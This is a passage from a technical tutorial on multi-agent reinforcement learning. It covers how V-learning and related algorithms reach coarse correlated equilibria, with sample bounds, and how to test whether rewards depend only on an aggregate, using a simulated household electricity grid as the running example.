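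Here $\Pi_i'$ is the set of deviations that agent i can consider, and $\mathrm{co}(\mathcal{M})$ contains the candidate games and all random mixtures of them. The decision-estimation coefficient $D_\gamma$ measures how far from equilibrium the agents have to play in the worst case, after subtracting γ for each unit of information that their play reveals about the true game.

In one-step games, $D_\gamma$ is at most about $A/\gamma$, up to a factor polynomial in $N$, and each agent has about $A$ possible deviations from a CCE. Choosing $\gamma$ close to $\sqrt{AK/\log A}$ balances the two terms and gives an error of about $\sqrt{A/K}$, up to logarithmic factors and a factor polynomial in $N$. The number of rounds needed to reach a given error therefore grows polynomially with $N$, even though the number of joint actions grows exponentially.

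Mixtures cause no problem in one-step games, because a random mixture of two such games is another one-step game with noisier payoffs. In a mixture of two Markov games, an unseen coin toss before each episode selects the transition rule. The result is usually not a Markov game, and $D_\gamma$ for such mixtures can be exponentially large even with few states and actions. The theorem thus gives no useful bound for Markov games, which need a different method, V-learning.

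Treating each multi-step policy as a single action would not solve this problem. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) notes that the standard algorithms for CE depend on each player having a manageable number of strategies. A household in the simulated grid chooses among three purchases in each of 195 combinations of period and state, so it has $3^{195}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{93}$.

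Foster and colleagues also prove that no bound of this form can hold for Nash equilibria. They describe a class of N-agent games in which each agent has only two deviations and $D_\gamma$ is at most O(N/γ). If such a bound held, polynomially many rounds would be enough for these games, but the query bounds imply that every algorithm needs exponentially many. Two players with exactly opposed interests avoid this difficulty, because they reach a Nash equilibrium if each independently plays its own part of a CCE.

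### What a CCE leaves out

A CCE is easier to learn partly because it guarantees less. It also needs a shared signal, and losing that signal can lower payoffs. In the earlier example, one coin flip determines which household buys two units and which buys none. If each household flipped its own coin, both would sometimes buy two or both buy none, and each household's average payoff would halve from 5.5 to 2.75.

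In the same arrangement, the coin assigns each household to buy nothing half of the time. Buying nothing is strictly dominated, which means that another option is better whatever the others do. Buying one unit earns 5, 4 or 1, depending on the neighbour, while buying nothing always earns 0.

A CE rules this out. A household always gains at least 1 by switching from buying nothing to buying one unit, so in an ε-approximate CE it receives the recommendation to buy nothing with probability at most ε.

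*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that in some congestion games, where a resource becomes less rewarding as more agents use it, all agents can even play strictly dominated actions in every round while their play approaches a CCE at the fast rate of 1/K. The proof uses adversarially chosen learning algorithms, so ordinary learners need not behave this badly, but a low-regret guarantee alone does not prevent it.

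The choice of learner can make dominated actions rare. According to *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022), the standard algorithm Hedge, which gives exponentially more weight to actions with better past payoffs, plays dominated actions with a probability that falls exponentially over time. Hedge needs full feedback, so to imitate Hedge under bandit feedback, the paper's algorithm has the agents take turns trying all their own actions while the others keep their policies fixed. Each update takes about N·A_max rounds, or 30 for ten households. The agents can agree on the schedule before the game starts and need no communication afterwards.

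CCEs can also differ widely in how well the group does. In the game with two households, the CCEs described earlier have total payoffs between 5 and 11, and we cannot tell from a low deviation gap which of them the agents have learned.

For some classes of games, including congestion games with linear costs, every CCE provably comes within a constant factor of the best total payoff. No such guarantee holds in general. In many-player games with a short description, an efficient algorithm can find a CCE, but *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) proves that it is NP-hard to find one whose total payoff is higher than the worst CCE's. When payoffs depend on the other agents only through an aggregate, however, the paper shows how to efficiently compute an approximate CE with a nearly optimal total.

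## Learn without a table of joint actions: V-learning

Low-regret learners reach a CCE of a one-step game, but Jin and colleagues point out that no computationally efficient algorithm achieves low regret over whole episodes of a Markov game in general. In their algorithm, V-learning, each household instead runs a small learner for every combination of period and state. Each learner accounts for later periods by using estimates of future reward.

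### What each agent stores and updates

For each period h and state s, a household stores an estimate $V_h(s)$ of the reward it can still earn from there, a count of its visits to s, and a probability for each purchase it could make. None of this grows with the number of neighbours, and the household doesn't need to observe what they buy.

$V_h(s)$ starts at H + 1 − h, the most that anyone could earn from period h onwards (5 in period 1, 1 in period 5), and all purchases start out equally likely. On its t-th visit to s in period h, the household draws a purchase, receives a reward r and sees the next state s′. It then updates its value estimate:

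$$\tilde V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,\tilde V_h(s)+\alpha_t\big(r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big),\qquad V_h(s)\leftarrow\min\{H+1-h,\ \tilde V_h(s)\}$$

with the learning rate $\alpha_t=(H+1)/(H+t)$ and a bonus $\beta_t$. Finally, it gives the learner for that period and state the loss

$$\ell_t=\frac{H-r-V_{h+1}(s')}{H}$$

and the learner adjusts the probabilities.

The learning rate makes recent visits count for much more than old ones. After 100 visits with H = 5, the first 50 carry less than 2% of the weight in the estimate, whereas in a plain average they would carry half. Early visits should have little weight because their updates used early values of $V_{h+1}$, which were far too high.

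V-learning overestimates values on purpose. An inflated $V_{h+1}$ makes unfamiliar states look attractive, so the household keeps visiting them until experience lowers the estimates. The bonus, $\beta_t=c\sqrt{H^3A_i\iota/t}$, keeps bad luck from pushing the estimate below the true value. Here $c$ is a constant and $\iota$ is the logarithmic factor of about 23 from the grid example. Even with $c=1$, the bonus exceeds 5, the highest possible value, until the household has visited a state about 350 times in the same period. Until then, its estimate for period 1 doesn't change. Anyone who implements V-learning will probably want a smaller bonus than the one in the theorem.

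The loss is between 0 and 1, and it is low if the purchase brought a high reward or led to a promising state. The pseudocode by Jin and colleagues correctly has a minus sign in front of $V_{h+1}$, but one line of their explanation has a plus sign by mistake.

### Two updates by hand

V-learning works with any suitable bandit learner. Jin and colleagues use follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), which first estimates the loss of every action from the one loss it observed:

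$$\hat\ell_t(a)=\frac{\ell_t\,\mathbb{1}\{a=a_t\}}{\pi_t(a)+\gamma_t}$$

The chosen action's loss is divided by roughly the probability of choosing it, which makes up for the visits on which the household chose something else. All other actions get an estimate of zero. The small number $\gamma_t$ stops a rarely chosen action from producing an enormous estimate. The new probabilities are

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\exp\Big(-\eta_t\sum_{j=1}^{t}\frac{w_j}{w_t}\,\hat\ell_j(a)\Big),\qquad \eta_t=\gamma_t=\sqrt{\frac{H\ln A_i}{A_i\,t}}$$

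where the weights $w_j$ favour recent visits in the same proportions as the value estimate does.

We consider one state in period 1 of a game with two periods and three purchases. We set the bonus to $0.2/\sqrt t$ to keep the numbers readable. The value starts at 2, and each purchase has probability 1/3.

On the first visit, the household buys two units, earns 0.6 and moves to a state it has never seen, whose estimated value is still 1. The learning rate is 1, so the new estimate is 0.6 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.8. The loss is (2 − 0.6 − 1)/2 = 0.2. Since $\eta_1=\gamma_1=0.856$, the estimated loss of buying two is 0.2/(0.333 + 0.856) = 0.168, and the probability of buying two falls to 0.302.

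On the second visit, the household buys one unit, earns 0.3 and reaches a state with a value of 0.7. The learning rate is now 3/4, so the estimate becomes 0.25 × 1.8 + 0.75 × (0.3 + 0.7 + 0.141) = 1.31. The loss is 0.5, and the estimated loss of buying one unit is 0.5/(0.349 + 0.605) = 0.524. The loss from the first visit now has a third of the weight of the new loss.

| | At the start | After visit 1 | After visit 2 |
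|---|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.31 |
| Probability of buying 0 | 0.333 | 0.349 | 0.371 |
| Probability of buying 1 | 0.333 | 0.349 | 0.270 |
| Probability of buying 2 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.359 |

Buying nothing is now the most likely choice only because the household hasn't tried it yet. Once it does, that choice will get a positive loss too, and over many visits the probabilities will come to reflect real differences between the choices.

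### Neighbours whose behaviour keeps changing

Suppose a household finds that buying two units on cold evenings earns a high reward. Its neighbours find the same, everyone buys more, and the price goes up. The household's average past reward for buying two overstates what it will earn tonight. Bandit algorithms designed for fixed odds, like those of a slot machine, rely on such averages, so they can choose badly here.

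V-learning therefore uses algorithms for adversarial bandits, whose regret guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, even one that an opponent designs after seeing all the learner's earlier choices. The neighbours aren't adversaries, but the guarantee still covers the losses their choices produce, as well as changes in the household's own estimates $V_{h+1}$.

The guarantee requires the losses for each visit to be fixed before the learner draws its action. Simultaneous moves meet this condition because, when the household reaches a state, the neighbours' current probabilities, the transition rule and the current $V_{h+1}$ already determine the expected loss of each purchase. The loss that the household observes is noisy but equals that expected loss on average.

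The same observation explains why the product of the action counts never appears. With ten households, the expected loss of buying two units averages over the 19,683 possible joint purchases of the other nine. The household only needs to compare its own three possible purchases, so it doesn't need to know which joint purchase occurred. After t visits, FTRL's weighted average regret is at most $10\sqrt{HA_i\log(A_i/\delta)/t}$ with probability at least 1 − δ. All agents learn from the same episodes, so the number of episodes depends on the largest action count, A_max, not on the sum of the action counts.

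### Why the estimates close in on an equilibrium

The proof compares two values for each agent, state and step. The upper value is the $V_h(s)$ that the agent computes. The lower value follows the same recursion with the bonus subtracted instead of added, and is used only in the proof.

Jin and colleagues show, by working backwards from the last step, that the upper value is at least what the agent could earn from its best deviation. Low regret means that the agent's recorded choices did almost as well as the best fixed action, and the bonus covers the shortfall. The lower value is at most what the agent earns by following the learned joint policy. The deviation gap is therefore at most the upper value minus the lower value.

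Let $\delta_h^k$ be the largest such distance, over all agents, at the state visited in step h of episode k. This distance comes partly from the bonuses at step h and partly from the distances at step h + 1 on earlier visits. Summing over all K episodes gives

$$\sum_{k}\delta_h^k\le HS+\Big(1+\frac1H\Big)\sum_k\delta_{h+1}^k+O\Big(\sqrt{H^3SA_{\max}K\iota}\Big)$$

The term HS accounts for the first visit to each state, when the agents have no data on it. The square-root term comes from summing the bonuses, which shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of visits n, over K visits spread across S states.

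The factor 1 + 1/H comes from the learning rate and is the total weight that one visit carries in all later estimates. Passing the error back through H steps multiplies it by at most $(1+1/H)^H$, which is below 2.72. With a plain average, an early visit's total weight would grow with the logarithm of K, reaching about ten after 20,000 visits. The same argument would then only bound the error's growth over five steps by a factor of about 100,000.

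Adding up the H steps and dividing by K, we get

$$\mathrm{gap}(\hat\pi)\le O\Big(\sqrt{\frac{H^5SA_{\max}\iota}{K}}\Big)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the output policy. The number of agents enters only because the upper and lower values have to be right for all of them at once. Each agent therefore gets an Nth of the allowed failure probability, which puts N inside the logarithm ι.

### Replaying old policies

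The output policy is a procedure for replaying probabilities that the households held earlier in training, not the set they hold at the end.

Before an episode, all households receive the same random seed. They use it to pick a past episode at random, say episode 800. Every episode starts in the same state, so they had already visited that state 799 times in period 1. They then use the seed to pick one of these visits, with the same weights as in the value estimate, so they usually pick a late one. If they pick the visit in episode 770, each household draws its purchase from the probabilities it held in period 1 of that episode.

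The battery then reaches a new level. Before episode 770, the households had perhaps seen this state 60 times in period 2. They use the seed to pick one of those 60 visits, say the one in episode 702, and use their period-2 probabilities from that episode. They continue like this, moving to earlier and earlier episodes.

The replay has this odd form because it mirrors how the households computed their values. In episode 770, the update for period 1 used the estimate for period 2 at that time, which was based only on visits in earlier episodes. Without the bonus, the value estimate for the first state would be a noisy estimate of what the replay earns.

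Households don't need to communicate during training, and during execution they need only the shared seed. They all see the same states, so they have the same visit counts and will use the seed to select the same episodes. With separate seeds, the guarantee would no longer hold, except in two-player zero-sum games.

The replay also makes the policy depend on history, because the purchase in period 3 depends on the episodes selected in periods 1 and 2. For the replay, the agents together must store HSK∑A_i numbers by Jin and colleagues' count, or 117 million for ten households and 20,000 episodes. A household changes its probabilities only for the states it visits, so storing one set of them per visit reduces the total to 3 million. Either way, storage grows with the length of training, but only linearly with the number of households.

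### How many episodes this takes

From the bound on the gap, V-learning finds an ε-approximate CCE within

$$K=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^5SA_{\max}}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

episodes. For the simulated grid with ε = 0.1, this comes to about 37 million for ten households, for twenty and for a thousand, as long as the number of states stays the same. The corresponding figure for a table of joint actions was 5.6 trillion for ten households.

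The figure of 37 million leaves out the logarithm and the constants, which are not small here. The logarithm alone raises it to about 850 million. Losses never exceed 1, so the regret guarantee for FTRL is useful at a state only after about 34,500 visits to it.

To find a CE, each household needs a bandit learner with low swap regret. Jin and colleagues build one from several copies of FTRL, one for each purchase. The copy for "buy one" learns what the household should have bought whenever it bought one unit. The household then chooses probabilities that stay the same if it passes every purchase through the matching copy. This raises the regret by a factor of $\sqrt{A_i}$, and the number of episodes becomes

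$$K=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^5SA_{\max}^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

or about 110 million for the grid. Song and colleagues prove the same bound for CCE but need H⁶ instead of H⁵ for CE, because their swap-regret learner is slightly different. Mao and Başar need H⁶ for CCE.

Some papers count steps instead of episodes, which adds a factor of H. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) lists V-learning as needing H⁶SA_max/ε² samples for CCE, which is equivalent to H⁵SA_max/ε² episodes.

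Any algorithm needs at least about H³SA_max/ε² episodes, so V-learning may use H² times as many as necessary, or 25 times as many in the grid. Jin and colleagues attribute one factor of H to the learning rate and think a finer analysis of the variance could remove the other. For long episodes, the dependence on H matters more than the number of agents. If the households traded in 48 half-hour periods instead of five, with the same 39 states, V-learning's bound would grow about 80,000-fold at the same ε, or almost 900-fold if ε grew in proportion to H.

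None of these results requires an aggregative reward. Each household's reward can depend in any way on who buys what, as long as it lies between 0 and 1. V-learning is therefore the baseline for any paper reporting that an aggregative reward lets agents learn a CCE or a CE without the number of samples growing exponentially with the number of agents, because V-learning already achieves this for general rewards. An aggregate may still reduce the dependence on H, A_max or the constants, or make it possible to learn something stronger than a CCE.

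### Updating in stages

V-learning weights recent visits more heavily, so its bandit learner has to keep weighted regret low, which most standard guarantees don't cover. Mao, Yang, Zhang and Başar (2022) avoid this by dividing the visits to each state and step into stages. During a stage, the agent keeps $V_h(s)$ fixed and collects new values of $r + V_{h+1}(s')$. When the stage ends, it replaces $V_h(s)$ with the plain average of those values plus a bonus, and restarts the bandit learner. All visits within a stage count equally, so an ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm is enough.

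Each stage is about 1 + 1/H times as long as the one before. Huang and colleagues use such stages in their algorithm for aggregative Markov games and show that the total number of visits is proportional to H times the length of the latest stage. With H = 5, the latest stage contains about a sixth of all visits, so the agent forgets old data about as fast as under the original learning rate. If the first stage has five visits, the value of a state with 20,000 visits changes only about 40 times, once per stage.

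### With a simulator

Li and colleagues reduce the dependence on H by assuming a simulator. Their algorithm, Q-FTRL, works backward from the last period and finishes learning each period before moving to the previous one. The agents can therefore use final values for the next period, whereas V-learning uses estimates that are still changing.

In every round, each household tries each of its own purchases once in each state, while the simulator draws the other households' purchases from their current policies. The household keeps a Q-value for each of its own three purchases, not for each joint purchase. After about H³/ε² rounds per period, ignoring logarithms, the agents have an ε-approximate CCE. The total is

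$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^4S\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

draws, or H³S∑A_i/ε² when converted to episodes. The guarantee holds for any ε up to H. The resulting policy depends only on the current period and state, so the households don't need to carry an episode number from one period to the next, though they still need a shared signal.

The sum appears because each household uses its own draws. The next table compares the bounds for the grid, again with 39 states and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms.

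| Method | Goal | Bound in episodes | 10 households | 20 households | 100 households |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of joint actions | CCE or CE | H⁴S²∏A_i/ε² | 5.6 trillion | 3.3 × 10^17 | 4.9 × 10^55 |
| V-learning | CCE | H⁵SA_max/ε² | 37 million | 37 million | 37 million |
| V-learning | CE | H⁵SA_max²/ε² | 110 million | 110 million | 110 million |
| Q-FTRL with a simulator | CCE | H³S∑A_i/ε² | 15 million | 29 million | 146 million |

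If all agents have the same number of actions, Q-FTRL's bound is lower than V-learning's only for up to H² agents (25 here). Li and colleagues accordingly call their result optimal only when the number of agents is fixed or grows at most logarithmically.

### Large state spaces

All the bounds so far grow with S, so they are of little use when the state includes the temperature in every home. Cui, Zhang and Du (2023) and Wang, Liu, Bai and Jin (2023) replace the table of states with linear function approximation. Each agent describes a state and its own action by a list of d numbers, such as the temperature, the battery level and the units bought. The methods assume that an agent's expected future reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, whatever policies the other agents follow. The number of episodes needed then depends on d instead of S. A list describing the joint action could need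 exponentially many numbers, so each agent must describe only its own action.

Wang, Liu, Bai and Jin's version, V-learning with policy replay, also produces policies that depend only on the current step and state. The earlier methods for large state spaces either needed a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε⁴ or had bounds that grew polynomially with the number of actions. Dai, Cui and Du (2024) removed both drawbacks. The linearity assumption is still strong because it must hold for every policy the neighbours might adopt while they learn.

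### Uncertain dynamics

A simulated battery may behave differently from the real one. In a robust CCE, each household judges a joint policy by its worst-case reward when up to a share ρ of the transition probability may shift towards worse states. Shi and colleagues (2024) showed how to learn a robust CCE with a simulator, but the number of draws their method needed grew with ∏A_i.

The usual remedy fails because the average of the worst cases can differ from the worst case of the average. Suppose an empty battery is worth 0, a full one is worth 1, and nature can shift up to ρ = 1/2 of the probability from full to empty. The neighbours are equally likely to leave the battery empty or full. If they leave it empty, the worst case is 0. If they leave it full, nature can empty it half the time, so the worst case is 1/2. The average of these is 1/4. But if we first average over the neighbours,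 the battery is full with probability 1/2, nature can shift all of that probability to empty, and the worst case is 0. A single observed next state therefore can't give an unbiased estimate of the worst case, and V-learning needs unbiased losses.

In a second paper from 2024, Shi and colleagues changed the definition of the worst case, so that nature shifts probabilities only after averaging over the neighbours. This reduced the product to a sum. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept the original definition and still removed the product. In each round, the simulator draws a whole batch of next states for one joint action, and every agent computes the worst case for that batch. With n draws, the average error is at most the range of the values divided by $2\sqrt n$, however many states there are. One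 batch serves all agents, so the bound contains A_max and not the sum:

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA_{\max}H^5D^4}{\varepsilon^4}\right)\ \text{draws},\qquad D=\max_i\min\{H,1/\rho_i\}$$

The rewards must be known in advance. The ε⁴ arises because the number of rounds and the size of each batch both grow like 1/ε². Wang finds that the new bound is smaller than the one containing the product when ∏A_i/A_max exceeds H²D³/ε². Ignoring logarithms, for the grid with ρ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1 this requires at least 13 households, so the older bound is still smaller with ten.

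### Faster rates and a limit

The gap in V-learning's bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) proves a much faster rate for CCE, about $\log(m)/m$ after $m$ iterations, improving on the previous best of $(\log m)^5/m$. Its agents adjust the size of their updates depending on how learning is going, and use the most recent payoffs to predict the next ones, which works well when everyone's policy changes slowly.

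But the new bound is on the number of iterations, not episodes. The method assumes oracles that give each agent the exact expected reward and next-state probabilities for each of its actions, given everyone else's current policy. Estimating these from play takes episodes, and the lower bound of H³SA_max/ε² rules out any rate faster than $1/\sqrt K$ for agents that learn from samples. The new bound is also proportional to N, and its constants are large. For ten households on the grid, it guarantees a gap of 0.1 only after about 50 billion iterations. Yorulmaz and Basar tested the method on nine small games with two players, two states and two actions each, so the experiments are little evidence of how it performs with many agents.

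All the guarantees above are for episodes of fixed length. In a discounted game, play never ends, and the weight on rewards shrinks by a constant factor at each step. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) prove that if PPAD problems need exponential time, independent learners cannot compute CCEs of such games in polynomial time to a tolerance that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. They also give an algorithm for independent learners that takes less than exponential time.

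The hardness result presumably concerns policies that do not change over time. If policies could change, the agents could end the game after H steps, when the remaining discounted rewards are negligible, and run V-learning on this shortened game. They would need a separate policy for each step, and H grows as the discounting gets weaker.

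## Check that the reward depends on an aggregate

V-learning reaches a CCE under any rewards, but Nash equilibria and team optima may be unreachable unless the rewards have some structure. Before relying on an aggregate, we have to check that each agent's reward depends on the other agents only through it, and that it is simple enough to help.

### The definition

In the grid, the price depends on the total that all households buy. If household 4 buys two units and household 7 buys none, household 1 pays the same as if they had done the reverse. Huang and colleagues call a Markov game aggregative if every agent's reward has this form:

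$$r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a)=r_{i,h}\big(s,a_i,\sigma(\mathbf a_{-i})\big)$$

The aggregator σ turns the other agents' actions into the aggregate, for instance by adding them up. Agents can have different reward functions, so one household may value heating more than another.

Economists have long studied one-step games of this kind. In Cournot's model of competition, from 1838, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Reinhard Selten named such games "aggregative" in 1970. Every two-player game qualifies, because the sum of the others' actions is just the other player's action, so the condition can exclude a game only if it has three or more players.

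Many papers define the aggregate over all agents, including agent i. This makes no difference for a sum, because a household can subtract its own purchase from the total, but it can matter for other aggregates. *Efficient Nash Computation in Large Population Games with Bounded Influence* (Kearns and Mansour, 2013, first released in 2002) gives the example of an aggregate that is the share of players who chose the majority action, without identifying that action. A player who wants to join the majority can't tell from this number whether to switch.

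The definition restricts rewards and leaves the transition rule alone, which may still depend on the full joint action. This matters for the joint Q-function, which adds the expected value of the next state to the reward:

$$Q_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a)=r_{i,h}\big(s,a_i,\sigma(\mathbf a_{-i})\big)+\sum_{s'}p_h(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,V_{i,h+1}(s')$$

Suppose household 3 has old wiring that drains the battery faster. Every household's reward is still aggregative, but the next battery level depends on who bought what, so the joint Q-function still needs 59,049 entries per state. For the Q-function to shrink along with the reward table, the next state must also depend on the joint action only through the aggregate.

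### Sums, counts and loads

The sum and the average carry the same information when N is fixed. The sum of the other purchases can reach 2(N − 1), so its range grows with N, while the average always stays between 0 and 2.

An aggregate can weight some agents more than others. *Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games* (Ghaemi, Kebriaei and colleagues, 2024) gives each agent its own weighted sum, $\sigma_i(\mathbf a_{-i})=\sum_{j\ne i}\omega_{ij}a_j$. The weight $\omega_{ij}$ is the strength of the network link from agent j to agent i, and is zero if there is no link.

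Sometimes a single total isn't enough, and the aggregate has to be the number of other agents that choose each action. For example, if heaters cause a voltage dip when they start, a household cares how many neighbours buy two units. A total of 2 could mean that one neighbour bought two units or that two neighbours bought one each. One-step games with this kind of reward are called anonymous games, and Goldberg and Turchetta study them in this form.

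When an action combines several resources, such as the roads on a route, the natural aggregate is the load on each resource. In the congestion games of Cui, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback*, agent i's reward is the sum, over the resources it uses, of a term that depends only on how many agents use that resource:

$$r_i(\mathbf a)=\sum_{f\in a_i} r^f\big(n^f(\mathbf a)\big)$$

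*Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (Cummings, Kearns and colleagues, 2014) covers counts and loads with one definition. The aggregate is a list of d sums, and each agent's contribution to each sum depends only on its own action. For counts, an agent adds 1 to the sum for the action it chose and 0 to the others. For loads, it adds its weight to the sum for each resource it uses.

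### How much the table shrinks

If nine neighbours each buy 0, 1 or 2 units, their total is between 0 and 18, which gives 19 possible totals. Household 1 has three possible purchases, so its reward table for one state and period has 3 × 19 = 57 entries instead of 59,049. With N households the table has 3(2N − 1) entries, or 597 for a hundred households.

To count the possible count vectors for k actions, draw N − 1 dots in a row, one for each other agent, and place k − 1 dividers among them. The dots before the first divider stand for agents that choose the first action, the dots between the first and second dividers for agents that choose the second, and so on. The row has N + k − 2 positions, and choosing which of them hold dividers fixes the counts. The number of count vectors is therefore

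$$\binom{N+k-2}{k-1}$$

which is 55 for ten households with three purchases, and 5,050 for a hundred.

| What household 1's reward depends on, besides its own purchase | Entries, 10 households | Entries, 100 households |
|---|---|---|
| Every other household's purchase | 59,049 | 5 × 10^47 |
| Counts per action | 165 | 15,150 |
| Sum or average | 57 | 597 |
| Sum over four neighbours | 27 | 27 |

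In the simulated grid, using the sum reduces the reward tables of all ten households together from 115 million entries to 111,150.

For a fixed number of actions k, the number of count vectors grows polynomially, like $N^{k-1}$, so it grows faster when agents have more actions. Goldberg and Turchetta note that a two-action game has only 2N² payoffs, because each of N agents has two actions and faces N possible counts. With six purchase levels and a hundred households, each household faces 92 million possible count vectors, compared with 496 possible sums. If the number of actions grows with N, the growth is exponential again. When a hundred agents each choose one of a hundred servers, each agent faces about 2 × 10^58 possible count vectors.

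Congestion games avoid this because an agent's reward is the sum of the rewards from the resources it uses. For the hundred servers, we only need the reward of each server at each load from 1 to 100, which is 10,000 numbers for all agents together. The same holds if agents choose combinations of resources. With 20 roads, a driver could choose from up to about a million combinations, but 20 × 100 numbers still describe the rewards of a hundred drivers. Cui and colleagues' algorithm therefore keeps one running average for each road and load, instead of one for each joint action. If drivers see only their total travel time, the algorithm has to estimate each road's share by regression.

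A small table can still take many rounds to fill. If the households buy at random, all nine neighbours buy two units in one round out of 19,683 on average, so the entries for a total of 18 stay empty about as long as a typical entry in the full table. A central operator that tells the households what to buy can visit all 57 entries in 57 rounds.

### An aggregate can encode every action

Number the other nine households from 0 to 8 and use the aggregate

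$$\sigma(\mathbf a_{-i})=\sum_{j=0}^{8}3^j a_j$$

This weighted sum is a single number, but it still records every purchase, each as a digit in base 3. If the aggregate is 11 = 2·1 + 0·3 + 1·9, then household 0 bought two units, household 2 bought one, and the others bought nothing. The aggregate can take 19,683 different values, one for each list of purchases, so the reward table again has 59,049 entries.

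Every Markov game is aggregative with such an aggregator. This includes the team game that rewards only one hidden joint action, where ten households need 29,525 tries on average to find it. If the shared reward depended on the plain total instead, the team would have to try at most 21 totals.

Kearns and Mansour point this out for players with two actions, using weights of 2^−j. More recent definitions can be just as permissive. *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (2026) defines an aggregator as any function of the joint action, and even the narrower additive form, $\sum_k g_k(s_k)$, allows the base-3 sum. One therefore can't infer anything about scaling from the word "aggregative" in a theorem without also knowing how many values the aggregate takes, or how smoothly the reward varies with it.

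### Smooth rewards need only a fixed grid

Suppose that the reward depends on the neighbours' average purchase m and never changes faster than L per unit of m:

$$|r_i(s,a_i,m)-r_i(s,a_i,m')|\le L\,|m-m'|$$

We can divide the range from 0 to 2 into G cells of equal width and replace the reward in each cell with its value at the midpoint. Every average is within 1/G of its cell's midpoint, so the error is at most L/G.

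For example, if a household's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls linearly by 0.5 as its neighbours' average purchase rises from 0 to 2, then L = 0.25 and 25 cells keep the error within 0.01. The household's table has 3 × 25 = 75 entries, however many neighbours the household has. With fewer than 13 households, the exact table of sums is smaller, so the grid is unnecessary.

The result depends on L staying fixed as N grows. This is reasonable if the operator adds generating capacity for each new household, so that the price depends on average demand. If a hundred households instead share a line built for ten, one more unit per household raises the load ten times as much as it would with ten households. L then grows in proportion to N, and so does the number of cells. A sudden jump in the reward can be handled by placing a cell boundary where it occurs. For example, if a fuse blows when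 average demand exceeds 1.5, a boundary at 1.5 is enough, because the reward only has to be smooth on each side.

The base-3 aggregate fails this condition. When it is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, neighbouring values are 1/19,682 apart, so a reward that jumps from 0 to 1 between two of them has a slope of 19,682. One household can also move the aggregate across two thirds of its range. Kearns and Mansour exclude such cases by bounding both the slope of the payoffs and each player's influence on the aggregate.

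If each of an aggregate's d components is divided into G cells, the grid has G^d cells. With G = 25, two components give 625 cells and five give almost 10 million. Cummings and colleagues search a grid of this kind for equilibria, and their algorithm's running time is exponential in d but polynomial in the number of players.

Designers can sometimes choose how steeply rewards change with the aggregate. In a market that Cummings and colleagues describe, each trader buys or sells up to one unit of each good, and the price of a good rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the surplus of buyers over sellers goes from −λ/2 to λ/2. One extra buyer moves the price by at most 1/λ, so a large λ makes rewards smooth. But a larger λ also raises the market maker's worst-case loss, which can be up to λ/16 per good. With λ = 100, an extra buyer moves the price by at most 0.01, and the market maker can lose up to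 6.25 per good.

### Testing a real system

The best check is to read the reward's formula, if it is available. Otherwise, we can test a simulator by changing what the other households buy while holding the state, the period and household 1's purchase fixed. We have to compare immediate rewards, because the total over an episode also depends on the transition rule. The transition rule needs a separate test of whether the probabilities of the next state change.

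The simplest test is to swap the purchases of two other households and check whether the reward changes. If no swap changes it, the reward depends only on the counts per action, because a series of swaps can turn any list of purchases into any other list with the same counts.

The reward depends only on the sum if it stays the same whenever one neighbour buys one unit less and another buys one unit more, as in changing (1, 1) to (0, 2). This test is enough because a series of such transfers connects any two lists with the same total. If swaps leave the reward unchanged but transfers change it, as with the heaters and the voltage dip, the reward depends on how many neighbours chose each action.

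A reward that changes by only 0.01 per transfer can still differ by 0.08 between two lists with the same total, because with nine neighbours it can take eight transfers to get from one list to the other. It is therefore worth redrawing all the neighbours' purchases at once while holding the aggregate fixed, and recording the spread between the highest and lowest reward. Half of the largest spread is the error δ of the best aggregative approximation.

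This check takes more repetitions when rewards are noisy. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, each of the two settings needs about 800 repetitions to reduce the standard error of their difference to 0.005.

Random tests can also miss rare exceptions. If 300 random tests show no change, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of all such tests would show one. But in the game with one hidden winning joint action, nearly every test compares two rewards of 0, and 300 tests have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. Tests should therefore include joint actions we have reason to suspect, such as those in which everyone buys the maximum.

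Without a simulator, we can search historical records for pairs with the same state, period, own purchase and total, but different purchases by the other agents. In the simulated grid, each period has 39 × 3 × 19 = 2,223 combinations to match on, so 20,000 episodes give an average of about nine records per combination, unevenly spread.

If actions are continuous, such as using any amount of electricity between 0 and 2 units, counting agents per action no longer works. Fukasawa (2023) proves in *The Use of Symmetry for Models with Variable-size Variables* that a continuous payoff that passes every swap test depends on the other agents' actions only through a list of sums: the sum of the actions, the sum of their squares, the sum of their cubes and so on. The list may need as many sums as there are other agents, so nine neighbours can require nine numbers. Passing the swap test therefore shows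 that the other agents' identities don't matter, but not that the payoff depends on fewer numbers.

The number of sums needed depends on the model. In one of Fukasawa's examples, consumers choose among products of different quality. If their random tastes follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail, their expected benefit depends on a single sum over the products. With another distribution, it may depend on as many sums as there are products. Fukasawa expects a few sums to be enough in many applications, which is plausible but needs checking in each case.

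### Different kinds of agents, and distance

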